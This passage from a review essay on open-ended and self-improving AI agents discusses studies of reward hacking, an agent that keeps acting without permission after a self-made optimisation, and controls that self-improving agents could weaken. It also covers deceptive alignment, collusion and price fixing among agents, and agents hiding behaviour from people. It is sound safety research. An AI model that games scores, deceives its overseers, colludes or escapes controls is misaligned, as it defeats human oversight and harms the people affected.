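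His claim is comparative, though, and most of these studies compare an agent with its own earlier version. Comparing agents improved by search with agents improved by people would be more informative. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system spent eight days rewriting a research agent and kept a new version only if it did better on data hidden from that agent. They then measured reward hacking (raising the measured score without doing the intended job) on a type of task the search had never used. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for later ones, compared with 39% for an agent that people had spent two years developing.

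Nobody had selected for less reward hacking, but the hidden data may explain the drop, because a trick that raises only the visible score wouldn't help an agent survive. One lineage on one type of task can't establish that search is safer than human engineering, but it is evidence against assuming the opposite. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) found that reward hacking rose from 26.4% to 57.8% as agents went from 10 to 100 steps of improving a program against an imperfect score. Those agents were improving other programs, not themselves. The choice of score probably matters more for reward hacking than whether the agent is rewriting itself.

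### Readable changes and recorded ancestors

Agents that rewrite their own code have one clear safety advantage over agents that change their weights, which is that people can read the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also records which agent produced which. If an agent behaves badly, researchers can trace the behaviour back through its ancestors, or replay the search from any of them, as biologists did with the citrate-eating bacteria.

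*Ouroboros* (2026), another self-developing coding agent, uses the version-control program Git to make its changes visible and reversible. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes logging every change to an agent's rules and tools, so developers can replay a run as it was before the change. Its authors haven't yet tested this on a self-improving agent.

People can read a change without foreseeing its effects, as the harmless-looking workflow shows. They may also be unable to keep up, because reading 80 changes is manageable but a faster system could make thousands. A saved ancestor is useful only if the system goes back to it.

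A different Zhang, with Wang and colleagues (2026), tested this last problem in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. In their example, an agent checks permission before every protected action. To save money, it starts storing the answer and checks again only when the user's access token changes. The modified agent passes every test. Later, the service starts letting people delegate permission, so someone else can withdraw it without changing the token. When that happens, the agent keeps acting without permission. The original program was slower but would still have been safe.

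The team ran 48 searches using the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive, and introduced a change like this partway through. In 22 of them, the search kept selecting an unsafe program through 100 edits because of its old high score, even though the archive also contained a correct one. When the team rescored the archive with up-to-date tests, all 48 searches chose a program that was correct on the main tests, but six of those programs still acted without permission in new tests the team had kept separate.

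Detecting a failure wasn't always enough to make a system safe, because some systems keep running the current program when every proposed replacement fails, even if the current program has failed too. This happened in 14 of the cases that Zhang and colleagues examined, and going back to the original program restored safety in all 14. They recommend running only programs that pass the current tests, and pausing if none do. In their main experiment, agents under such rules still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of the tests.

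These rules work only if the agent can't rewrite them. *Ouroboros* treats the agent's prompts, tests and review rules as security risks, because the process that improves the agent could also weaken them. It keeps a spending cap and an emergency stop outside the agent's control. If agents can also edit the procedure that selects their successors, developers have to recheck any guarantee they established for the old procedure, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out.

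## Can cooperative agents be produced by choosing the environment and the population?

Tests and outside controls deal with a bad agent after the search has produced it. Designers could also try to make bad agents rarer by choosing the environments in which agents develop and the other agents they meet.

Clune warns that ruthless competition could breed violent and deceitful agents. By the same reasoning, agents should become generous or honest where those traits help them succeed. Designers would then build a world in which behaving well is the best way to succeed, and let the search find agents that do it. They would not have to write a reward for good behaviour, which nobody knows how to do well.

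### When does helping pay?

Biologists have worked out when natural selection can favour helping even though it costs the helper something. The best-known condition is Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964:

r × b > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, r, is roughly how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene for helping. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If the helper loses 1 offspring and the recipient gains 3, helping siblings can spread because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, but helping cousins can't because 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, which is less.

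Helping can also pay between strangers who keep meeting. Suppose two agents choose each round whether to help each other, at the same cost and benefit, and the chance of another round is always w. Two agents that help until the other stops each gain 3 − 1 = 2 per round, over an average of 1 / (1 − w) rounds. An agent that never helps gains 3 from such a partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. So helping is better when:

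2 / (1 − w) > 3, which means w > 1/3

If the chance of meeting again, w, is 0.9, the helper's expected payoff is 20 and the cheat's is 3. Lowering w to 0.2 cuts the helper's payoff to 2.5, which is less than the cheat's 3. In general, helping does better than cheating when w × b > c, which is Hamilton's rule with w in place of relatedness.

The designer of an artificial world controls all of these quantities. They can make help more valuable, let agents meet repeatedly, or pair helpers with other helpers, which works like relatedness even among agents with no common ancestor. But none of these changes favours helping someone who can never repay it, and people may turn out to be in that position.

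### Breeding for friendliness

People have also selected animals directly for good behaviour. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Experimenters regularly tested the pups by offering them food while trying to stroke them, and let only the tamest breed, at most about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes, because they wanted any change to come from the genes. By the tenth generation, 18% of pups were in the tamest class, which sought out people and licked them as dogs do. That share rose to 35% by the twentieth generation and to 70–80% by the time Trut wrote, after 30 to 35 generations.

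Ecoffet and colleagues take the foxes as evidence that an open-ended process can produce agents that respond very well to later shaping. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the founding foxes came from stock that Canadian fur farmers had been breeding since the nineteenth century, so the experiment didn't begin with wild animals. This undermines some claims about how domestication works, but the rise in tameness during the experiment still looks like a result of selection.

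The fox experiment was easier than the AI case for two reasons. The experimenters could measure the exact trait they wanted, which was friendliness towards people. The foxes also did not know what the test was for, whereas an agent that understood the test could pass it by acting tame.

Selection can also go badly wrong when the measure is less direct. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles from whichever groups had the fewest adults. Part of what evolved was cannibalism of eggs and young, rather than the restraint in reproducing that one might have hoped for. Ecoffet and colleagues give two failures from outside the laboratory: an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without controlling it.

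### Letting evolution choose what agents enjoy

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) describes the cooperation experiment closest to an AI-GA. (This is Jane Wang; Rui Wang led the work on POET.) Reinforcement learning trained the agents' behaviour, and a slower evolutionary loop changed what they found rewarding.

Five agents at a time played one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples don't grow back in a patch that agents have picked bare, so the group does best if everyone holds back, but each agent gains by grabbing what it can. Agents could also fine each other 50 points at a cost of 1. Each agent learned from this total:

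total reward = own points + u(recent points of all five players)

The function u is a tiny neural network whose weights evolve. If its output is positive when others do well, the agent is in effect rewarded for their success.

Without u, agents scored a total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. When partners were random, giving each agent its own u and copying the agents with the best individual scores didn't help in Cleanup and helped moderately in Harvest, because selection favoured selfish versions of u. Two changes solved both games. One was to match cooperative agents with each other, which is Hamilton's condition in another form, though matching did nothing without an evolving u. The other was to give all five players the same u and select it by the group's total score, which worked even with random partners.

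So a search can find prosocial motives that nobody wrote down, and it found different ones for the two games. But the designers still supplied a lot. Matching relied on an accurate measure of cooperativeness, such as time spent cleaning, and the shared u relied on a group total, which is close to writing a reward for good behaviour. The agents could also see exactly how well everyone was doing. Most importantly for safety, the designers decided who belonged to the group. If an agent's u counts only the other agents, training gives it no reason to care about anyone outside that group.

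### Does a mixed population help?

Agents with identical good motives can still cooperate badly, as McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, found in very similar games. They gave each agent a preferred split of rewards, written as an angle. At 0° an agent wants only its own reward, at 45° it wants others to get as much as it does, and at 90° it wants everything to go to others. The agent then maximises:

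own reward − weight × gap between the preferred and actual angles

They trained populations of 30 agents, some with one shared angle and others with a spread of angles around an average. These are average total rewards, with equality in brackets, where 1 means that everyone gets the same and 0 that one agent gets everything:

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
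| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° (altruists) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The pure altruists produced a high total reward, but a few agents collected most of it while the rest served them, because some agents had to receive what the others gave. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's reward, which was much higher in the mixed populations.

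They conclude that variety helps, but the evidence is less clear than it seems. The best mixed populations averaged 75°, and the experiment had no uniform population at 75° to compare them with. At 45°, where it had both kinds, mixing made little difference to the totals. Wider spreads of angles helped slightly in HarvestPatch, mainly when the average was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup. Much of the benefit may have come from agents being very generous without being entirely selfless.

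### Cooperating with strangers

Agents that train together can learn to cooperate in ways that work only with each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 80 tests to detect this. Agents train in one of 21 games and are then tested in the same game with unfamiliar agents, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority. One kind of test instead fills every place with copies of a single agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

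The team trained three standard algorithms in a selfish form and a prosocial form, in which the players shared all rewards equally. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse in the tests. In two of the games, some of them matched the selfish agents during training but scored close to random play with unfamiliar players. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only the prosocial agents learned to play much better than random.

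The strangers' earnings may be the more relevant measure for safety. Leibo and colleagues suggest them as a rough indication of how trained agents might affect people. On average, the strangers earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, which is encouraging, though the strangers were other programs playing simple games. A designer who kept only the agents that scored best for themselves would have discarded many of the agents that were better for others.

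Training with varied partners can fix the exploitability. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting always scores higher in a single round but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The helping game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 is an example. The agents played 100-round matches, half against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies with random settings, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other. When the team removed the fixed strategies or told agents who their opponents were, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

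The agents came to cooperate by extorting each other. An agent that faces many kinds of opponent learns to work out during a match how its opponent plays, and to adapt. That makes it open to extortion, because the other player can act so that giving in is the agent's best response. Weis and colleagues froze one adaptive agent and trained a second against it, and the second learned to force the first into lopsided cooperation. When two extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and further training turned this into mutual cooperation.

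These agents therefore cooperate with partners who can resist. The frozen agent adapted within a match but could not learn across matches to resist, and its partner exploited it. People dealing with a much more capable agent could be in a similar position.

Language models can learn this sort of conditional cooperation too. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a small model trained with a method called Advantage Alignment cooperated almost fully with copies of itself and with a player that always cooperated, and defected against one that always defected. This result is more encouraging than the extortion experiment because the model didn't exploit the unconditional cooperator.

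### Cooperation across generations of language models

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment with language models that was closer to evolution. Twelve agents played twelve rounds of a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets double that amount. No pair met twice, so a recipient couldn't return a donation, but a reputation for generosity could bring donations from others. After each game the richest half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. This continued for ten generations.

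In theory, agents that use reputation, helping only those who have helped others, can also hold out against cheats if q × b > c, where q is the chance of knowing the recipient's record, b is what the recipient gains and c is what the donor gives up. Donations doubled here, so q had to exceed one half, and after the first round donors always saw the recipient's latest donation. But agents that help everybody do just as well while there are no cheats, so they can become common, and cheats can then return and exploit them. Stable systems need agents that refuse to help cheats and don't damage their own reputation by refusing.

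Of three models from 2024, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, and only in three of its five runs. The first generation gave away 50–54% of its resources on average in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold of initial generosity below which a society ends up in mutual defection. With five runs this is only a guess, but it suggests that chance in the first generation can determine how cooperative the tenth is. GPT-4o's societies became less generous. An option to punish others seemed to help Claude, which used it in 0.06% of encounters. It made Gemini 1.5 Flash much poorer, because Gemini punished in 14% of encounters.

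GPT-4o behaved differently in another environment. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) placed 50 GPT-4o agents in networks to play repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, and evolved their written strategies for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every network, although its stability depended heavily on the network's structure. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but repeated meetings are an obvious possible cause.

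*CoopEval* (2026) reports that more recent models consistently defect when a dilemma is played only once, whether or not they reason first. Of the four remedies the study compared, contracts with payments and trusted mediators worked best. Such institutions can make defection unprofitable without changing the agents' goals, so they protect people only while they remain in force.

### Selecting for obedience

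Richard Ngo, who also wrote the essay on environments as a bottleneck, explored the general strategy in a 2020 series of posts called *Shaping safer goals*. He thought general AI might come from training many agents together in open-ended worlds, where their motives would come mostly from dealing with each other rather than from the reward the designers wrote. Designers would then have to influence those motives by changing the structure of the world. For example, if agents could see each other's intentions more easily than humans can, cheats would find it harder to pass as cooperators, and cooperators could seek each other out.

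In one of the posts, Ngo proposes selecting for obedience. An altruistic agent might overrule people for what it took to be their own good, so a willingness to follow instructions could matter more than altruism. An environment might favour obedience if agents got much more done as specialists under a coordinator than alone. They would learn to carry out other agents' instructions, and people would later take over as coordinators. Ngo presents the series as speculative brainstorming and says he isn't confident in any of the techniques.

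Another post, *Multi-agent safety*, explains how the plan could fail. Suppose an agent has learned to want resources for their own sake because gathering them was useful early in its training. Its developers then train it to run a company without hoarding resources. It might lose the old goal, or it might keep the goal and pretend to obey until it has more power (deceptive alignment). It would look like a good chief executive in both cases. A little extra training probably wouldn't remove such a deep motive, much as human drives are hard to remove.

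An agent that learned obedience because the coordinator controlled the rewards may have learned to defer to whoever is in charge. In that case, its obedience would do little to protect people once they lost control. An obedient agent is also only as safe as the person giving it orders. Since 2020, AI companies have trained language models to follow instructions directly, using human examples and ratings, so teaching obedience through a society of agents now looks less necessary. It could still matter for agents grown from scratch.

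### People as outsiders

Even if we succeeded completely in producing cooperative agents, they might not be safe for us. They would have evolved to cooperate within a population that did not include people, and evolved cooperation often does not extend to outsiders. In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated early human groups and found that altruism towards one's own group and hostility to outsiders could evolve together, although neither was likely to evolve alone. In the simulations, groups whose members would fight for each other won the wars. A designer who made groups compete to encourage cooperation could unintentionally produce agents that were also hostile to outsiders.

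Cooperation between agents can also harm people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents working for different firms might collude to fix prices. They leave open how to produce agents that evolve cooperation when it benefits society but refuse to collude against people.

Cooperating agents could do worse things than fix prices. A large group of agents could, in principle, pool what they learned about a computer system and break into it together, even if none of them could do so alone. Training that made them better at cooperating would make the attack more dangerous, unless it also taught them to care about the people who depended on the system.

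Sheth and colleagues question the hope that open-ended systems of many agents might settle into cooperative behaviour and regulate themselves. They argue that coordination is not evidence of reliable self-regulation, that behaviour in a controlled setting may not carry over to long and loosely constrained ones, that groups can amplify failures, and that a group can settle into harmful behaviour even when each member's incentives look benign. This seems right, but it is only an argument about what we can infer. A population that had met many kinds of outsider in training might well treat people better than one that hadn't.

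Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by training agents in cooperative worlds, then introducing partners who are slow, easily fooled and unable to repay a favour or punish a cheat, and measuring what happens to those partners. Hamilton's rule and related rules predict that selection for success within the group won't protect them. If the agents treated them well anyway, their cooperative disposition would have spread beyond the conditions that produced it, and the case for this approach would be much stronger.

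### Teaching the disposition directly

The alternative is to teach a model how to treat people, and why. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

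This last result matters for designing cooperative worlds, because an agent that has practised cooperating in a thousand games may have learned only what works in those games, much as the model had learned what worked on the test. Better results on one test don't show that the model has good values either, but direct teaching has a clear advantage because it can be about people from the start.

Direct teaching therefore looks like the better first choice for systems built on foundation models, with varied partners as a useful addition because they can make agents harder to exploit. An agent that a search has grown from scratch cannot be taught this way at first, because without language it cannot understand advice or stories. Its designers would have to rely on choosing its worlds and partners until it could understand an explanation, and by then it might already have motives of its own.

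## Must superintelligence be open-ended?

Clune thought open-ended search was the more likely way to reach general AI, but not the only one. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and argued that any artificial superintelligence, a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. If so, nobody could avoid the safety problems of open-endedness by building superintelligence some other way.

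### Surprising, but possible to learn from

Clune was content to judge open-endedness by eye, but Hughes and colleagues offer a formal definition. It involves a system that turns out a series of products and an observer who tries to predict them. The system might be a research lab that publishes papers, for example, and the observer a student at another lab. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended to this observer if it meets two conditions:

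- novelty: for every t and every T > t, some later T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)
- learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, some later product would always be even harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history makes any given future product easier to predict. A student who knew only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers would help the student predict the later ones.

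Suppose an observer who has seen t products predicts the T-th with an error of T − t. After 10 products, the observer's error is 10 on the 20th and 20 on the 30th, so the system is novel. After 20 products, the error on the 30th falls from 20 to 10, so the system is also learnable.

A television showing random static fails the novelty test because, once the observer has learned how often each shade appears, the thousandth frame is no harder to predict than the hundredth. If someone keeps switching the television between unrelated channels, it may go on surprising the observer, but it fails the learnability test because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) gave an earlier definition that required only that a process keep producing things the observer considers new. Hughes and colleagues added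 learnability partly to exclude endless but uninteresting novelty.

Their definition still counts some dull systems as open-ended. Suppose you flip a coin repeatedly and keep a running total, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. The best prediction of any later total is the current total, and its expected squared error is T − t, the number of flips in between. The running total is therefore open-ended, even though the flips are not. Hughes and colleagues might reply that the observer decides what is interesting by choosing how to measure error. But they require the observer to choose without knowing anything about the system, so an observer who just wanted to predict numbers would have to accept the coin total as open-ended.

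In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) make the related criticism that an agent can keep producing novel, learnable strategies without getting better at its task. They propose measuring the minimum information about its environment that an agent needs to earn a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep this amount growing in proportion to time.

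A row of eight slot machines can't qualify, because three bits are enough to specify which one to play. The paper's positive example amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The agent's expected reward is the total value of the switches it turns on. The values average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 84% of the switches lower the reward, but there are always more switches with positive values to find. A variant in which each reward is only 0 or 1 also qualifies, so endless learning doesn't require endlessly growing rewards.

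Zhu and Van Roy's definition seems to capture something that Hughes and colleagues missed, but it is much narrower. It applies only to problems in which each choice earns an immediate reward that someone has to specify. It would be hard to apply to a research lab or to a search with no fixed goal.

### Open-ended to whom, and for how long?

Under the 2024 definition, the same system can be open-ended to one observer and not to another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could learn nothing from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might understand them all but find nothing new. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable.

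Whether something is open-ended also depends on the time horizon. A person who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles may find them open-ended until their memory fills up. After that, they might forget what a derivative is and find an article on the chain rule harder than before, which violates learnability.

Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to four kinds of system, mostly from the viewpoint of a human observer:

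| System | Its products | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Successive strategies during training | Yes, but only within Go |
| AdA | Successive versions of the agent | Yes, for about a month |
| POET | Pairs of courses and agents | Yes, until the agents can cross every possible terrain |
| Foundation models trained on fixed data | Their outputs | No, to anyone who can model the training data |

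Even experts who had learned from AlphaGo's earlier strategies kept losing to its newer ones. An average player would stop understanding its strategies much earlier, and an observer who already knew perfect play would never be surprised. POET is learnable because it changes its courses a little at a time, so an observer can learn a lot about a course from its ancestors.

Foundation models are not open-ended, for the same reason that the static is not. Someone who had fully learned the distribution of a model's training data would have nothing left to discover in its output. No human can learn the whole internet this way, so a model trained on it can look open-ended to people who ask it about many subjects. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no system in 2024 was both general and open-ended.

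### Why superintelligence might need it

Their main argument is that people and societies advance by continually inventing and discovering things, so a system that couldn't do this would fall behind us in one of the most important things we do and wouldn't be superintelligent.

They also argue, on practical grounds, that a fixed collection of human data probably won't be enough. Good data may run short, and people seldom record in full how an idea developed, including the failed attempts. Hughes and colleagues accept that a sufficient dataset is possible in principle, since any superintelligence will have learned from some total body of data that someone could have collected beforehand. But they think collecting it that way would be very inefficient, because a discoverer has to choose each experiment based on the results of the last.

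Silver and Sutton (2025) make a similar case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that an AI trained to imitate the reasoning of 300 years ago would have thought about physics in Newton's terms, and that people got past those terms by testing ideas against the world. They also think human ratings limit what an agent can learn, since it can't discover a strategy that the raters undervalue. They would rather reward measurable results, such as a student's exam scores or the strength of a new material. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more with the help of a proof-checking program.

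Hughes and colleagues suggest four overlapping ways to make foundation models open-ended:

- Reinforcement learning, with agents that set their own goals and a model inside the system that stands in for the human observer, steering the agents towards what people would find new and learnable.
- Self-improvement, in which a model produces its own hypotheses, evaluates them with the help of tools, and learns from the results.
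- Task generation, which keeps the tasks difficult but learnable as the agent improves, perhaps using the internet or a learned simulation as the environment.
- Evolutionary algorithms that use a language model to vary and select prompts or programs.

Researchers have since pursued all of these, in systems such as SIMA 2 and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument is strongest if a superintelligence must excel at long research projects. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, characterises superintelligence by performance alone. Roughly, the system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and must do it at least ten times faster. On a scientific problem, this would surely take a long series of discoveries that build on each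 other. So even a standard that doesn't mention open-endedness seems to require it for as long as the project lasts. *ASI-Bench* (2026), a set of 60 research projects that give the AI less and less guidance about method, explicitly requires the AI to create new knowledge.

But this supports a weaker conclusion than Hughes and colleagues want. A system could outdo every human research effort and still eventually run out of discoveries. A superintelligence used only to file tax returns might never produce anything novel, so superintelligence requires at most the ability to run an open-ended process.

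The argument also concerns what a superintelligence can do, and leaves open how people would build it. A system might learn to do research without coming out of an open-ended search, much as a student can learn to do research at a university. Only the practical argument about data bears on method, and it is a forecast about efficiency. According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026), however, Genewein and colleagues argue for a closer link. They suggest that if intelligence is a kind of search, a suitable open-ended search should lead to increasingly strong general performance.

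Choosing humans as the observer causes a more awkward problem. A system far ahead of us would eventually produce things from which we could learn nothing. Seeing more of its work would no longer reduce our errors, so it would stop being open-ended to us. Hughes and colleagues accept that such systems stay open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers. But the system would still be superintelligent, so the claim that superintelligence must be open-ended to humans is false for the systems furthest ahead of us.

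The thesis could require only that the system be open-ended to some observer, perhaps another AI or the system itself. That requirement is easier to defend but much less informative, since even the coin total meets it. The best version is probably that a superintelligence must be able to keep making useful discoveries that some capable observer could learn from. Whether people could learn from them too would depend on how its developers designed the system.

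### New mathematics in 2026

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues expected that gains from scaling foundation models alone, on passively collected data, would soon plateau, and said such scaling would not be enough for superintelligence. Two years later, models were producing new mathematics on a large scale. Genewein and colleagues list several examples, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. Another is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers.

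Another of their examples is a batch of hundreds of manuscripts from OpenAI. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported that the batch contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

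None of this refutes the forecast, which was about passive data alone. The leading models also learn by trial and error, often on automatically generated tasks. The forecast looks rather good in that respect, because companies turned to methods much like those Hughes and colleagues recommended. Genewein and colleagues think training on self-generated data may overcome a shortage of human data "relatively smoothly". But because the methods changed, we can't tell from these models where scaling on passive data alone would have stopped.

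It is less clear whether the new models are open-ended. If one fixed model wrote all the OpenAI manuscripts, their order is arbitrary. If a mathematician shuffles them and reads the first 100, the 300th will on average be exactly as hard to predict as the 700th, so the series fails the novelty test, as the static does. Apparently a system can produce much new knowledge without being open-ended in the formal sense. Either the definition is too strict or discovery does not require open-endedness, and both possibilities weaken the thesis.

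The larger process might still qualify as open-ended. Companies train new models partly on what earlier ones produced, and mathematicians can give the new models harder problems. But human mathematics was open-ended long before anyone used AI for it, so the whole process could qualify even if the AI contributed nothing open-ended of its own.

Researchers could test the AI's part more directly by asking mathematicians to predict the methods and results of successive models, with and without having studied the earlier models' work. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring open-endedness by how well people predict a system, but nobody seems to have done this for the mathematics of 2026.

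Cao and Yang argue that current AI is not open-ended because it searches among concepts that people have supplied and relies on people's checks to tell it when it has succeeded. They ask whether a model that had never encountered mathematics could look at five apples, seven chairs and three people and invent the concept of number. In their account, a new concept has to pay for itself:

cost of the concept + cost of the solutions with it < cost of the solutions without it

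The measure here is description length. If a concept takes 20 symbols to define and shortens each solution from 10 symbols to 5, it reduces the total over ten problems (from 100 symbols to 70) but increases it over three (from 30 to 35). The concept must also let the system solve some problems that it couldn't solve before with the same amount of searching.

They are right that people chose OpenAI's problems and that a proof checker applies a fixed test of success. But mathematicians often need new definitions to prove hard theorems, so it is an empirical question whether the models' proofs contain any that others will reuse. Cao and Yang wrote in July, before the OpenAI batch appeared. Their standard is demanding, since the value of a concept like entropy became clear only through later work, and few AI results are old enough to judge that way.

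### Can a model keep learning from its own discoveries?

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that generates candidate results, checks them, keeps those that pass and retrains on them. One danger is that it becomes stuck on its early successes. Suppose two results start out equally likely, and each round of retraining favours the one the system has already found, with strength η. The analysis also allows for an anchor of strength λ that pulls the model back towards a fixed starting distribution. After n rounds, the found result is more likely than the other by a factor of:

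without an anchor: e^(η × n)

with an anchor: less than e^(η / λ), however large n is

If η and λ are both 0.1, the factor without an anchor is about 2.7 after 10 rounds and 22,000 after 100, so the system may never find the other result. With the anchor, the factor never exceeds 2.7. But the anchor only preserves the chance of results the system could already produce. To reach new ones, the system needs something else, such as a way to combine ideas, a broader form of exploration or help from people.

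Checking also becomes harder as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 1,000. If one candidate in 100 is a new discovery and the rest are wrong, the system accepts about ten discoveries for every error. If only one in 10,000 is a discovery, it accepts about ten errors for every discovery, and then trains on those errors. This is much less of a problem in mathematics, where proof checkers make very few mistakes, but most sciences have no checker that reliable.

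Each new discovery may also take more resources than the last. Avestimehr and colleagues find that when the remaining results become rarer according to a common statistical pattern, the total resources needed for D discoveries grow in proportion to D^α, with α above 1. If α were 2, ten times as many discoveries would take 100 times the resources. Training on self-generated results can therefore take a model well beyond its human data, but it isn't guaranteed to keep producing discoveries with a practical amount of resources.

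### Keeping people in the loop

In their paper's section on safety, Hughes and colleagues say that research on safety and open-endedness should proceed together. They worry first that an open-ended AI's discoveries might help people cause harm, and that an agent that explores aggressively could do damage itself, especially if it learns the wrong goal or exploits a flaw in its reward. They suggest using existing methods that limit an agent's side effects or keep its exploration safe.

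They also worry that an open-ended system would be hard to guide, because it may have no clear objective to correct and is unpredictable by design. It could produce obscure theorems or useless proteins, so it would need to take direction and also alert people to unexpected results that might matter. Society would have to adapt as well. Governments might need to change rules quickly when something new appeared, because a harmful technology could become entrenched if they waited too long for evidence.

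Even if each part of the process were safe, the combination might not be. Two systems that are each open-ended on their own could interact in a way that stops both from making progress, leaving people and AI unable to respond to new problems. Hughes and colleagues want safety measures that improve as they deal with failures, but don't say how to build them.

The concern most closely tied to their definition is that people may not understand what a system produces, and so couldn't oversee it properly. Hughes and colleagues say that such a system may be unsafe and would no longer be open-ended to people, because people could no longer learn from it. They therefore recommend systems that explain themselves or aim to teach their observers, and treat this as a minimum requirement for any system worth building.

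The claim about open-endedness more or less follows from the definition, although prediction isn't quite the same as understanding. Anyone can predict the coin total as well as chance allows without learning anything worthwhile. The link with safety is weaker. A system that designed ever deadlier poisons could be open-ended to the chemists who studied it. The definition also covers only the products the observer looks at, so a mathematician might follow every proof a model wrote and still have no idea what the model would do with more power.

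People can also sometimes rely safely on things they don't understand. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true even if nobody can follow the proof. This works because the theorem is a precise statement, but nobody has stated as precisely what it means for an agent to do no harm. Human understanding of powerful agents therefore still seems very valuable, even though it is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for safety.

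Hughes and colleagues also hope that developers will move in the same direction to make their systems useful, because people need to understand a system's discoveries to use them. This is only partly true, since a company could sell an effective drug without knowing how its AI came up with it. Waiting for people to catch up would also slow the system down, so developers may have to choose between a system that people can follow and one that makes discoveries faster.

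Silver and Sutton see a similar trade-off. They expect agents that learn mainly from their own experience to be harder to interpret, and to give people fewer chances to step in if they work alone for long periods. But such agents could notice when they were upsetting people and change their behaviour, and people's reactions could be used to correct a bad reward before it did too much damage. This would help with mistakes that people notice in time, but an agent might learn to avoid complaints by hiding what people complain about.

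They also point out that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow how fast AI can improve itself. A drug trial can't finish overnight, even if a very capable system designed the drug. But this delay is much less of a limit in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check a result quickly, and a large part of AI research is software.

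## Do open-ended systems need a safety science of their own?

Hughes and colleagues discussed safety in one part of a paper about capability, but Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) devote all of *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* to it. They argue that open-ended AI has safety problems of its own, that existing methods alone are unlikely to solve them, and that researchers should tackle them before anyone deploys such systems widely. The position paper offers arguments and examples but no experiments. It was first posted in 2025 and published a year later at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

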